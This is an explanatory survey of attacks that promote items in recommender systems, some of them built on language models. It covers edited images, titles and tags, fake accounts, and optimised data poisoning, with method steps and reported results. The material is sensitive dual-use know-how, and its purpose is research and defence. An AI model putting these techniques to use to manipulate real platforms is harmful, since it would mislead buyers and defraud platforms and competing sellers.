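# Attacks on recommender systems that combine edited item features with fake accounts, under black-box access

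## What does a recommender learn from, and what can an outsider change?

A recommender system picks the few items from a large catalogue that a particular person will see, such as products, books, games or videos. Sellers can make money when their items are recommended, so some try to manipulate the recommendations. An outsider can do this in two ways. The first is to edit the item's features, which are the information the system uses about the item itself, such as its title, description or image. The second is to open fake accounts that click on, buy or rate the item, so that the system records forged interactions alongside real ones. The older literature calls this second method a shilling attack. A combined attack uses both methods on the same item. How much either method changes the recommendations depends on what the recommender learns from.

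### Interactions, features and hybrids

Collaborative filtering learns only from interactions between users and items. If people who bought one item also tended to buy another, the system recommends the second to the next buyer of the first. *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012) calls the method "content agnostic" because it needs only an ID for each item. Matrix factorization, a common form, assigns every user and every item a short list of numbers, called a vector, and adjusts the vectors until those of a user and an item match well wherever the two have interacted. Editing an item's title has no effect because the title never enters the calculation. A long-tail item, one with very few interactions, ends up with a poor vector because training has almost no data to fit it to.

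A content-based recommender learns from item features. It builds a profile of what a person has liked and compares each item's description with that profile, "without considering the opinions of others" (*Recommender Systems*, 2023). A new item can therefore score well on its first day if it has a description. Fake purchases have little effect on a purely content-based system because one customer's purchases do not enter another customer's profile.

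Most working systems are hybrids. He and McAuley (2015), in *VBPR*, built one for shopping sites that show a photograph of each product, and a simplified form of their score serves for hybrids in general:

score(u, i) = bᵢ + pᵤ · qᵢ + tᵤ · fᵢ

Here bᵢ is the item's bias, a single number for how well item i does with all users. pᵤ and qᵢ are the vectors that collaborative filtering learns for user u and item i. The last term multiplies the user's tastes in features, tᵤ, by the item's features, fᵢ. The dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the results added up. The full model also has a constant and a user bias, which cancel when the system ranks items for one user. It also includes a term for how much users overall like a certain look, and a step that compresses 4,096 image features into about twenty numbers. In training, the system takes an item the user liked and one the user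 has not interacted with, and adjusts the numbers so that the first scores higher than the second.

The feature term matters most for items with few interactions. On Amazon women's clothing, He and McAuley measured how often a model ranked an item the user had chosen above one the user had not. Adding image features raised that rate from 0.70 to 0.78 over all items, and from 0.53, barely better than chance, to 0.68 for items with few interactions.

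Editing a title or image changes fᵢ, which affects only the last term, but does so for every user as soon as the platform recomputes the features. Forged interactions have no effect until the platform retrains the model. Then bᵢ rises because more accounts appear to like the item, and qᵢ shifts towards the other items the fake accounts interacted with. Retraining can also change the values for real users, pᵤ and tᵤ, because it fits everything together, but it leaves the seller's features fᵢ unchanged.

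The basic reason to combine edited item features with fake accounts is that the two might succeed together when each would fail alone. Suppose a target item, the one the attacker wants recommended more often, scores 1.8 for some user, and tenth place on that user's list requires 3.0. An edit that adds 0.7 raises the score only to 2.5, and fake accounts that add 0.8 raise it only to 2.6. Both together raise it to 3.3, which puts the item on the list. These numbers are invented, and real effects need not add so neatly.

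### When the recommender is a language model

A sequential recommender takes a user's interactions in order and predicts the next one. An LLM-based sequential recommender uses a large language model to make this prediction from text. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's input as an instruction stating the task plus example histories, each with the item that came next. The paper's attack, PUDA, is the most fully developed attack on such a system that combines edited item features with fake accounts.

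In *A Bi-Step Grounding Paradigm for Large Language Models in Recommendation Systems*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to recommend films. Each training record contains an instruction asking for a new film, a history of titles such as "Traffic (2000)" and "Fargo (1996)", and, as the correct answer, the title of the film the user watched next. The trained model then generates a title. Because this title may not match a real film, a second step converts it and every catalogue item into vectors, called embeddings, and ranks the catalogue items by their distance from the generated title, nearest first. *SPRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the recommender that Zhao and colleagues later attacked, follows the same procedure.

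In a design like this, the hybrid formula no longer cleanly separates the two methods. Editing an item's title changes the item's embedding, and so its distance from whatever the model generates. The title also appears in the history of every user who has interacted with the item and, after retraining, among the answers the model has learned to give. A long-tail item has few interactions, so its title rarely appears in either place. Fake accounts add interactions, which put the edited title into the training text.

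It is less certain how much forged purchases affect the model. Bao and colleagues found that extra training data helped their system only modestly, and inferred that language models learn little about popularity or about which items people choose together. Gao and colleagues, however, found that training on interaction histories tilts a model towards items that are already popular. When the method of Bao and colleagues was used on video-game data from Steam, three items made up 39 percent of all recommendations. Both findings could be true, since a model may learn which few items are very popular and learn very little about the rest. A modest number of forged purchases of an obscure item would then have little effect. Gao and colleagues also warn that items whose titles contain common words, such as "the", can be recommended too often regardless of the user, which suggests that wording alone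 can change a ranking.

*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that text has gone from a side signal to the main input, making promotion by editing easier to do and harder to detect. This holds for recommenders that identify items by their text, but not all do. *Bridging Items and Language* (2023) distinguishes designs that use ID numbers from designs that use descriptions, and argues for using both. Some live systems also don't use the language model to rank items directly. In the advertising system of *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Reasoning-Augmented Recommendations* (2026), tested on about 40 million users, a language model summarises each user's interests, and a conventional model uses those summaries, among other inputs, to rank items. *L2Rec* (2026) likewise feeds user and item embeddings into an existing pipeline on a social platform. The hybrid formula remains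 the better guide for such systems.

### What counts as an attack, and what the attacker knows

A promotion attack tries to get chosen items into more people's recommendations. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) groups it with demotion, which pushes a rival's item down, and separates both from attacks that try to spoil everyone's recommendations. Individual vendors typically want to promote or demote particular items, while a competing platform has more interest in spoiling the whole system.

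Attacks also differ in when they act. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as inserting or modifying training data, and evasion as altering the input to a trained model. Fake accounts of the kind described here are a form of poisoning. A title edit is evasion when the platform feeds the new text to a trained model, and becomes poisoning if the platform later retrains on its updated catalogue. Zhao and colleagues trained their victim model, the recommender under attack, on the edited titles, so their results for title edits measure the effect of poisoning. An earlier attack that they cite rewrote the text only at test time, so its results are not directly comparable with theirs.

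In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Few outsiders could know this much, but the assumption is useful for testing the worst case. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system's internals and uses the same interface as ordinary users, perhaps submitting queries and looking at the output. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know the architecture but not the parameters.

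Researchers draw the line between grey-box and black-box access in different places. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) counts access to a subset of the training data as grey-box. Zhao and colleagues call their setting fully black-box, although their attacker sees 20 percent of the real interactions. They argue, reasonably, that part of the interaction data is public anyway because shops publish reviews. In this looser sense, a black-box attacker sees recommendations and some public interactions but not the model's parameters, its code, its full training data or the prompt (the instructions that the platform gives to a language model).

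The combined attack assumes roughly this kind of outsider, who wants more exposure for one or a few items, usually unpopular ones, without attracting attention. The attacker knows the public interactions and the catalogue, and has three means of attack.

- The attacker can edit its own items. Yang and colleagues point out that merchants normally maintain their own titles and descriptions through tools the platform provides, so this takes no break-in at all.
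- It holds a limited number of fake accounts. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) caps them at 1 percent of real users and gives each no more interactions than an average user has; Zhao and colleagues allow 2 percent.
- It can query the real system a limited number of times, and gets back a list of recommendations without the probabilities behind it. Attackers often spend these queries on building an imitation of the system to practise on.

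Studies often consider only one of the two methods. The attacker in *GuardAgent* edits text and sends queries but controls no fake accounts, while much of the older work uses fake accounts but leaves the item's description unchanged. A real seller could plausibly do both, so the combined attack is reasonable to study, though fake accounts equal to 1 or 2 percent of all users would be a lot on a large platform.

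### Measuring success

The experiments repeatedly use two scores, HR@K and NDCG@K. HR@K, the hit ratio, is the share of users whose top K recommendations include the target item. Yang and colleagues count only genuine users who have not already interacted with the target, which keeps fake accounts from inflating the score. NDCG@K gives more credit the higher the item ranks. With one target item, each user contributes 1 / log₂(rank + 1) if the item is in the top K and zero otherwise, and the score is the average over users. *From Implicit to Explicit feedback* (2021) gives this formula for a single relevant item.

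Take five users and one target item:

| User | Rank of the target | Counts for HR@10 | Counts for NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.431 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 0.289 |
| D | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.600 | 0.344 |

If an attack lifted the item from rank 10 to rank 2 for user C, HR@10 would stay at 0.600 while NDCG@10 rose to 0.412. If it lifted the item from rank 180 to rank 11 for user E, neither score would change. An attack can therefore make real progress without changing HR@10, which is one reason to report HR@50 as well.

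The same metrics also measure ordinary accuracy, where the relevant item is the one the user actually chose next. A high HR is good for the platform when it measures accuracy, but bad when it measures an attack's success. Scores also depend on how many items are ranked. Some accuracy studies rank the right item against only 100 or 999 random others, and *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) warns that this can reverse which of two models scores higher, compared with ranking the whole catalogue.

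Published attack scores are often small percentages. On Amazon beauty products, Zhao and colleagues report an HR@10 of 0.0405 percent for PUDA, or about four users in 10,000. Recommending ten random items to each user from that catalogue of 54,542 would show any given item to nearly two users in 10,000.

Their NDCG@10 for the same test is 0.0408 percent, which is odd because no user can add more to NDCG than to HR when there is one relevant item, so NDCG should never exceed HR. The discrepancy may come from how Zhao and colleagues averaged over their five target items, which they do not explain, or from an error in the table. Either way, differences in the last digit or two of these scores deserve little weight.

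## How far does editing an item's features go on its own?

Sellers write and illustrate their own listings, and recommenders that use those listings rely on them most for items with few interactions. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, point out that every item starts with few interactions, and that this problem is worst on second-hand sites, where many items are one of a kind. They add that a platform could stop sellers from changing a picture once the item has interactions, which would make the first upload the seller's main opportunity to manipulate it.

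### Moving a picture towards what people like

A recommender that uses pictures converts each one into a feature vector, the fᵢ of the hybrid formula, with a neural network. Small changes to the pixels can change this vector a lot while the picture looks much the same. Earlier researchers used such changes to make a network misclassify a product. Liu and Larson targeted the ranking instead, and tested three attackers, each with less knowledge than the last.

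The first is an insider who knows every user's tastes, tᵤ. Against VBPR, the hybrid recommender for product photographs, the insider searches for the pixel change δ that maximises

Σᵤ tᵤ · f(X + δ)

where X is the original picture, f gives its features, and no pixel may change by more than a limit ε. The sum runs over all users. Since the tastes can be added up before multiplying, this pushes the picture's features in the direction of the average user's taste. No ordinary seller has this information, and Liu and Larson include the insider as a worst case.

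Their second attacker, the expert, knows only which network extracts the features (often a public one) and which product sells well. The expert changes the pixels of the promoted product's picture until its features are as close as possible to the bestseller's. The third attacker knows only which product is the bestseller, and pastes a small picture of it beside the promoted product. To promote a pair of shoes, for example, this attacker adds a picture of Levi's jeans and a line of text about matching them.

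Liu and Larson used a conventional recommender to shortlist 1,000 items for each of 34,244 users in Amazon data on men's clothing. They then added a new item to each shortlist and had a visual recommender rank the items. The table gives the percentage of users who had the new item in their top five, averaged over 1,000 new items. AlexRank recommends the items that look most like a user's past choices, while DVBPR learns its own image features and scores items on those alone.

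| Picture | AlexRank | VBPR | DVBPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Altered by the insider | 82.96 | 26.78 | 72.11 |
| Altered by the expert | 0.36 | 1.50 | 6.46 |
| With the jeans pasted in | 0.17 | 0.27 | 1.81 |

The insider did least well against VBPR, the only one of the three systems whose score also includes terms learned from interactions. The other two rows are closer to what a seller could do. The gains in those rows are uneven, and on data from the second-hand site Tradesy, the pasted picture lowered the item's hit rate on two of the three systems.

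These attacks allowed changes of up to 32 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, which can leave visible marks. In a smaller test on 100 items with a limit of 4, the expert reached only 0.21 percent of DVBPR users, compared with 5.54 percent at a limit of 32. On VBPR, the expert's edited pictures did worse than the originals. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues, 2020) presented an attack that needs no inside knowledge and uses queries to guide the changes.

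The test also favored the attack by putting the new item on every user's shortlist. Liu and Larson argue that platforms do add some new items to shortlists so that those items can start to collect interactions. But the shortlist was otherwise built from interactions alone, so without a reserved place a new item would probably not get onto it, however good its picture. Fake accounts could in principle help a new item get onto the shortlist.

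Pixel changes also have to work after the platform processes the upload. Wang, Cao and colleagues simulated a short-video platform's compression, rescaling and cropping in *Beyond Covers and Titles* (2026). A pixel attack designed with full knowledge of the model put new videos in the top 500 for 91.5 percent of targeted users before processing and 0.6 percent afterwards. Liu and Larson found that JPEG compression alone often failed to stop their attacks, so the rescaling and cropping may matter, though the two tests used different systems.

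Visible edits survived much better. Wang, Cao and colleagues had a program try combinations of captions, stickers, recolouring, cropping and hashtags, with up to 200 attempts per video. The best edit raised a new video by 32 percentile points on average and increased the share of targeted users with the video in their top 500 from 1.5 to 15.2 percent. The captions and hashtags came from videos popular with the target audience, but the same search with random words still gained 25.7 points, so most of the gain came from trying many edits and keeping whichever one the model happened to score too highly. The program could see exact scores for 500 users, which real creators rarely can, but it still gained 24 points when it chose edits using a stand-in model instead.

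### Rewriting titles and descriptions

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, changed only item titles, and only after the recommender had been trained on the original ones. They first tried edits a seller might make unaided. On Amazon beauty products, 0.46 percent of users had the item in their top 50 under its original title. Adding words such as "great" and "best" to the end of the title lowered that share to 0.39 percent, and asking GPT-3.5 for a more attractive title raised it to only 0.58 percent.

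A search guided by the recommender did far better. The most effective method on this data, TextFooler, finds the words in a title that most affect the result, swaps them for near-synonyms one at a time, and keeps the swaps that help. Changing fewer than four words per title raised the share to 2.84 percent, after about 104 queries per item. On sports goods and toys the increase was about fivefold. The recommender under attack was RecFormer, which turns the text of a user's history into a vector and matches it against the text of each item. These figures are for a version without extra training on each shop's data. With that training, the attack was weaker, reaching 1.89 percent on beauty products, and the plain GPT-3.5 rewrite lowered exposure.

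The attack is harder than its query count suggests. To check a candidate title, Zhang and colleagues measured its exposure over a random tenth of all users, more than 2,200 people on the beauty data. A seller with a few accounts sees only the recommendations made to those accounts. Tuning titles on another model is also risky. Titles tuned against TALLRec also increased the item's exposure on CoLLM, which uses the same underlying language model, LLaMA, but reduced it on RecFormer, which uses a different one.

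Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, argue that an attack need not be limited to small edits, because the seller controls the text and can replace all of it. Their attack, TextSimu, makes an unpopular item's description resemble those of popular items.

1. The attacker finds the popular item whose text is closest to the target's and uses it as a reference.
2. From the 50 closest popular items, a program extracts 20 typical keywords. For a bar of soap these included "artisanal" and "luxurious".
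3. A language model plays five sales experts with different personalities. Each rewrites the description in the style of the reference, using the keywords, and the model then merges the versions.
4. The attacker submits the text, looks at how often the system recommends the item, and has the experts revise it over several rounds.

Four recommenders that identify items by text alone were each trained on the edited descriptions. The target item appeared in the top 50 recommendations for 2.8 to 7.4 percent of users on beauty products, depending on the recommender, and for 0.9 to 1.3 percent on office products. Fifty random recommendations would show a given item to 0.54 percent of users in the beauty catalogue, which has 9,247 items, and to 0.025 percent in the office catalogue, which has 202,514. Relative to chance, the attack was therefore much stronger on office products, at about 36 to 51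 times the random rate, compared with 5 to 14 times on beauty products.

Wang, Gao and colleagues also ran TextFooler, but it reached only 0.12 percent on beauty products, with the same recommender that Zhang and colleagues had moved to 2.84 percent. Zhang and colleagues edited titles after training, chose targets at random and checked each change against the recommender, while Wang, Gao and colleagues trained on the edited text and chose unpopular targets. Neither paper tests these differences separately to find which ones matter. Small word swaps may depend on quirks of one trained model, which retraining would change, whereas a description that resembles popular ones should still resemble them after retraining.

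### Changing tags

Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, edited only the tags of films. Their recommender averages the text vectors of the films a user has watched, retrieves films with similar vectors, and has a language model reorder them. The aim was to promote long-tail films and demote popular ones at the same time. Each candidate tag t for film i gets the score

log[ P(t | target group) / P(t | present group) ] × similarity(t, i)

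For a long-tail film, the target group is the popular films. The first factor is large when a tag is common among popular films and rare among obscure ones, and the second is larger for tags that suit the film being edited. Nazary and colleagues compared per-item edits, which take candidate tags from films similar to the one being edited, with uniform edits, which take tags from one pool for the whole catalogue.

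In one typical setting, changing one tag per film by the per-item method reduced the recommender's bias towards popular films by 2 percent, while uniform edits increased it by 49 percent, the opposite of what the attacker wanted. Both methods reduced the long-tail films' share of recommendations in every setting, from 0.73 percent to 0.46 percent with one per-item tag and to 0.15 percent with one uniform tag. Moderately popular films gained share, although the attack did not target them.

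Nazary and colleagues conclude that long-tail items are harder to manipulate, but their evidence is thin. The data cover 365 users and 3,079 films. The hit rate for long-tail films fell from 9.09 to 4.55 percent, which appears to be a drop from six hits to three out of 66. The attack also changed tags across the catalogue, including those of popular films, whereas a seller can edit only its own items. A single film with new tags among unchanged rivals might do better or worse than the films in this test.

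### Using real interactions to choose the edit

*AUV-Fusion* (Ling, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a feature-only attack, although Ling, Wang and colleagues describe it as a fusion of user interactions and changes to images. The attacker reads the histories of 10 percent of real users to decide how to alter the target's picture, but creates no fake accounts and adds no interactions.

The method starts with a graph linking users to the items they interacted with. Each user's vector combines information from those items, from other users of those items, and so on. A second graph links items that look alike and is used to build a visual profile for each user. Ling and colleagues add this profile to the user's vector, and a small neural network converts the sum into a change to the target item's picture.

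A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then applies the change. The attack compresses the picture into a smaller numerical form and adds noise and the planned change to it. The model removes the noise over 50 steps to produce a new picture. Training rewards pictures that match the users' vectors while keeping the content and structure of the original.

The targets were the ten items with the fewest interactions. On the men's clothing data, the attack put a target in the top five for 2.05 percent of VBPR users, compared with 0.24 percent for the best competing attack, which copies the visual style of popular items. On DVBPR the figure was only 0.11 percent, about the same as for unedited new items in Liu and Larson's test, which used the same recommender and data but different items. On Tradesy data with VBPR, the attack and the same competitor each put a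 target in the top 20 for 1.37 percent of users. Liu and Larson's insider attack, presumably run without its inside knowledge, reached only 0.12 percent on VBPR, which suggests that it had depended heavily on that knowledge.

The interaction data may not have helped much. When the generator redrew the picture without the user-driven change, the hit rate on VBPR was still 0.82 percent. Ling and colleagues give no score for the original pictures, so part of this may be exposure the items already had. When they trained the attack on Tradesy data, without any Amazon histories, it scored 1.88 percent against the Amazon recommender, almost as much as with those histories. The attack may have learned what appeals to clothes shoppers in general, or what this kind of recommender tends to rank highly, rather than much about the users of one shop.

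### Why editing alone falls short

Editing does less for an item with little history when the recommender uses that history. TextSimu could lift unpopular items because the recommenders it attacked represented items by text alone. In a hybrid, an edit does not raise the item's low bias bᵢ or change its learned vector qᵢ. Wang, Cao and colleagues found that their visible edits gained 19 percentile points on a system that also used IDs for established videos, compared with 32 to 34 on systems that used only content. Popular items can gain more even when the recommender uses no IDs. On RecFormer, which uses none, Zhang and colleagues' best attack on beauty products added 2.4 percentage points of exposure for the 150 most popular items and 1.5 for the 150 least popular. A seller with an obscure product can still gain from editing, but less than a seller with a popular one.

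Buyers also read the edited text. One of Zhang and colleagues' most successful edits changed "Smart Tablet" to "Canny Table" in the title of a Fisher-Price toy. This raised the toy's exposure from 0.8 to 7.7 percent of users, but the title no longer described it. They call such titles acceptable to human readers based on automatic measures of similarity and fluency, but that is hard to believe of this one. A language model asked to correct the titles undid most of the effect of typos, but much less of the effect of synonyms.

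TextSimu's rewritten descriptions read well, but they can be false. In its example, the new description of an inexpensive lavender soap includes a "precise quad-milling process", which isn't in the original and comes from the French soap used as the reference. A buyer might not notice, but a competitor or the platform could. Wang, Gao and colleagues built a detector that identified the rewritten descriptions with F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 would mean no errors.

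Edits to pictures can be harder to notice. Ling and colleagues showed 100 people pairs of original and altered pictures for five seconds each, and found that people had more trouble picking out the original when the other picture was altered by their attack than by competing attacks. Liu and Larson suggest avoiding artificial changes, for example by photographing shoes on someone wearing a popular pair of jeans. Such a picture would show the product accurately and be very hard for a filter to flag. They made examples but didn't test how well these worked at scale, and a cruder version, with the jeans pasted in, was the weakest of their three attacks on the clothing data.

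## How do fake accounts raise an item on their own?

In a hybrid recommender, fake accounts can change an item's bias, bᵢ, and its learned vector, qᵢ, while editing the item's features can change neither. The direction the vector moves depends on the filler items, which are the other items the fake accounts buy.

### How forged interactions move an item

Take a small shop with four real customers and two fake ones, where 1 marks a purchase.

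| | Tent | Boots | Wok | Knife | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiker 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiker 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cook 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cook 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fake 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fake 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose matrix factorization has given the hikers, the tent and the boots the vector (1, 0), and the cooks, the wok and the knife the vector (0, 1). Before the attack nobody has bought the target, so its vector is (0, 0) and it scores zero for everyone. When the system retrains with the fake accounts, they get vectors close to (1, 0) because they shop like hikers. The first number in the target's vector, x, now has to fit two fake accounts that bought the target and two real hikers who did not. If a purchase counts twice as much in training as a missing one, the best x is the one that minimises

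4(1 − x)² + 2x²

which is 2/3. The target now scores 0.67 for each real hiker, while the wok and the knife score zero, so it becomes the first thing the shop recommends to them. It still scores zero for the cooks. This example keeps all the other vectors fixed, and with 1,000 real hikers instead of two, the same two fake accounts would raise the target's score only to 0.004.

In practice, training moves the vector in small steps. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, write out the step for a common method that compares an item an account bought with one it did not:

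q ← q + α (1 − σ(Δ)) pᵤ

Each step adds a fraction of the account's vector, pᵤ, to the vector of the item it bought. α sets the step size, Δ is how far the bought item's score exceeds the other item's, and σ converts Δ to a number between 0 and 1. The amount added is largest while the bought item still scores lower than the other.

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, found indirect evidence of this pull. Fake profiles designed using models that multiply vectors also worked on a model that measures the distance between vectors. The researchers infer that the target item had moved closer to real users.

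### The classic profiles

Early attackers chose filler items by simple rules. Many papers, such as *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025), call the deliberately chosen ones "selected items" and use "filler" only for the rest, but in the broad sense both are filler items. The table gives the four classic attacks as *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2024) and *Defending Grey Attacks by Exploiting Wavelet Analysis in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) describe them.

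| Attack | Filler items | Ratings for the filler items |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Near the average of all ratings in the system |
| Average | Random | Near each item's own average |
| Bandwagon | Some very popular items, the rest random | Top ratings for the popular items, the rest as in a random or average attack |
| Segment | Some items similar to the target, the rest random | Top ratings for the similar items, the lowest for the rest |

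In all four attacks, the fake accounts give the target a top rating to promote it. The average attack requires knowing every filler item's average rating, and the segment attack requires knowing which items resemble the target. The fake hikers in the example carried out a segment attack. On a site that records only clicks or purchases, attackers have no ratings to choose, so the random and average attacks become identical.

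Random and popular filler items do little against current models. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues tested them on Amazon beauty products, with an unpopular target item and fake accounts equal to 1 percent of real users. The target was in the top ten for 0.01 percent of users both without an attack and with random filler items, and for 0.03 percent with popular ones (a bandwagon attack). Random items probably pull the target in too many directions, while popular ones pull it towards the typical customer, for whom it has the most competition.

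### Choosing profiles by optimisation

Later attacks compute the filler items. Tang and colleagues write the task as two nested problems:

choose F to minimise A(θ\*), where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(R + F, θ)

F stands for the forged interactions, R for the real ones and θ for the model's parameters. In the inner problem, the platform trains its model as usual on all the data because it cannot tell F from R. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses F to minimize A, which is small when the trained model scores the target well above other items for real users. The attacker uses A instead of HR@K because many small improvements leave HR@K unchanged.

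The choices are discrete, since an account either buys an item or doesn't. In the main test by Tang and colleagues, on check-ins from the social network Gowalla, 131 fake accounts could each visit any of about 14,000 places, which allows roughly 2 to the power of 1.8 million sets of profiles. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, also choose ratings, and note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

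Attackers usually get around this by treating each purchase or rating as a continuous number, improving the numbers in small steps, and converting them back at the end. Fang and colleagues also build the fake accounts one at a time. On data from the review site Yelp, with fake accounts equal to 0.5 percent of users, their attack showed a randomly chosen target item to 150 times as many people. A random item usually starts with very little exposure, so even this increase may mean few people.

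Retraining also makes the forged data hard to improve, because the attacker has to know how each change would alter the retrained model. Calculating this exactly requires storing the model at every training step and working backwards through all of them. Tang and colleagues found that earlier attacks skipped this calculation and treated the trained model as if it did not depend on the forged data. In a toy test with 900 real and 100 fake users, working back through all 100 training steps put the target in the top ten for 57 percent of real users. Working back through only the last five steps reduced that to 37 percent but used far less memory.

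An outsider cannot retrain the victim model, so the attacker designs the fake profiles on a surrogate, an imitation trained on public data, and hopes they also work on the victim. Tang and colleagues tested this on Gowalla by promoting five places at once to six recommenders, one of which was the surrogate itself. When the five came from the less visited half of the catalogue, between 0.05 and 0.7 percent of users had at least one of them in their top 50 before the attack, and between 1.1 and 1.9 percent did afterwards. Fifty random places would include at least one of the five for about 1.8 percent of users, so the attack raised obscure places from well below chance to roughly chance. The most popular places usually gained more percentage points.

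### Promoting the target without demoting the favourites

DDSP, the attack that Zhao, Zheng and colleagues propose, addresses a side effect of earlier methods. Those methods try to rank the target above the items at the top of each user's list. Lowering the other items serves this goal as well as raising the target does, so recommendations get worse and the platform may notice. DDSP instead minimises the squared gap

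(s(u, i) − s(u, t))²

between the target's score for user u and the score of each item i in that user's top list. The pressure stops once the target draws level. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues argue that this promotes the target and the user's favourites together. But while the target is behind, closing the gap also lowers the favourites, so the conflict is smaller but does not disappear. A second term moves the target's vector towards those of the favourites and away from those of other items.

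Because the two goals conflict less, DDSP trains the surrogate on both at once instead of solving one problem inside the other. The surrogate is SASRec, a sequential recommender that learns a vector for each item ID, and it starts with 10 percent of the real interactions. The attack then repeats three steps.

1. For each fake account, it starts a history with a random item and asks the surrogate for likely next items.
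2. It extends the history with suggestions that score well and also differ from the items already there. Without this second condition, the surrogate tends to suggest the target over and over.
3. It retrains the surrogate on the real and forged histories together.

The experiments used three Amazon datasets, with one unpopular target item in each and fake accounts equal to 1 percent of real users. The attacked models were SASRec itself and CL4SRec, a sequential model trained differently. The table shows the percentage of real users who had the target item in their top ten recommendations, with the stronger of two versions of DDSP.

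| Products | Victim | No attack | Best rival attack | DDSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | SASRec | 0.01 | 3.51 | 4.29 |
| Beauty | CL4SRec | about 0 | 2.67 | 3.17 |
| Sports | SASRec | 0.03 | 2.98 | 5.94 |
| Sports | CL4SRec | 0.06 | 3.27 | 4.07 |
| Toys | SASRec | 0.02 | 4.30 | 4.66 |
| Toys | CL4SRec | 0.05 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

In the first row, about 224 fake accounts caused an almost invisible product to be shown to about 960 of 22,363 real users. This effect is large, but it might have been much larger or smaller for a different target product. Part of it comes from giving the fake accounts varied histories. In the simpler version of DDSP, dropping the diversity condition lowered the result on SASRec from 4.04 to 3.34 percent on beauty products and from 5.46 to 4.61 percent on sports goods.

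It is less clear that DDSP preserves accuracy better than other attacks. On beauty products, SASRec's ordinary HR@10 fell from 7.70 to 7.32 percent under DDSP, compared with 7.27 percent under the strongest rival and 7.30 percent under random profiles. The only large difference was on CL4SRec, where a rival attack halved accuracy on the same products and DDSP barely changed it.

### Profiles that transfer to other models

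Fake profiles tuned on a surrogate model may exploit quirks that the victim model doesn't share. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the attack by Tang and colleagues on MovieLens film ratings, with WRMF, a matrix factorization model, as the surrogate. The attack raised the targets' HR@10 by 32 percent on WRMF but by only 16 to 22 percent on three other models.

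Their remedy, SharpAP, adds a third level to the nested problem:

choose F to minimise the largest value of A(θ\* + δ), for any δ no longer than ε

After training the surrogate on the poisoned data, SharpAP shifts the surrogate's parameters slightly in the direction that weakens the attack most. It then improves the fake profiles against this shifted model, retrains the surrogate and repeats. The parameter shift added about 4 percent to the running time of the attack by Tang and colleagues.

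Xie and colleagues used fake accounts equal to 1 percent of users and promoted five random films at once. The table gives the percentage of MovieLens users with at least one of the five in their top 20.

| Victim | No attack | Attack by Tang and colleagues | With SharpAP added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate) | 6.14 | 7.43 | 7.83 |
| BPR | 2.94 | 3.33 | 4.34 |
| LightGCN | 4.17 | 4.91 | 6.42 |
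| SGL | 1.71 | 1.96 | 2.29 |
| SimGCL | 1.52 | 2.03 | 2.34 |

SharpAP improved on the original attack for every model. The gain was largest on BPR and LightGCN, at about 30 percent, and was only 5 percent on WRMF. Xie and colleagues also give gains of 48 percent on BPR and 27 percent on WRMF, but those compare SharpAP with no attack.

The gains are also small in absolute terms. On Amazon books, with 52,643 users, adding SharpAP raised the result on BPR from 0.125 to 0.140 percent, or about eight more users. For less popular films on MovieLens, SharpAP raised the result on WRMF from 0.49 to 0.53 percent. By comparison, 20 random films would include one of five targets for about 3 percent of users.

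Xie and colleagues' proof that SharpAP limits the loss in transfer assumes that the victim's parameters lie within ε of the surrogate's. This is hard to accept literally, because rotating all the vectors in a factorization model leaves every score unchanged, so even two training runs of the same model can produce parameters that are far apart. The experiments are better support, but some of the reported results are odd. SimGCL's result without any attack is 1.52 percent in one MovieLens table and 2.42 percent in another, and two of the SharpAP results are identical for two different surrogates.

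### Forged histories against a generative recommender

In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) attacked recommenders that identify each item by a short code derived from its title and description, or from the content of a video. A language model reads the codes in a user's history and generates the code of the next item, one part at a time. Related items can share part of a code. In one example, a digital caliper and a digital angle gauge have the same first part. The attacker cannot change any text, code or prompt, and can only add histories and query the system.

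AlignPoison aims to have the system recommend an unpopular target item to people who have just interacted with a chosen popular item, called the trigger, rather than to everyone. Each forged history contains one or two filler items, then the trigger, then the target. To choose the filler items, the attacker queries the system with candidates and checks how high the trigger ranks in the results. The attacker also counts how often each candidate appears in the system's recommendations, as a rough guide to its popularity. AlignPoison combines the two measures into a score and uses the best-scoring candidates more often, but spreads the forged histories over several of them.

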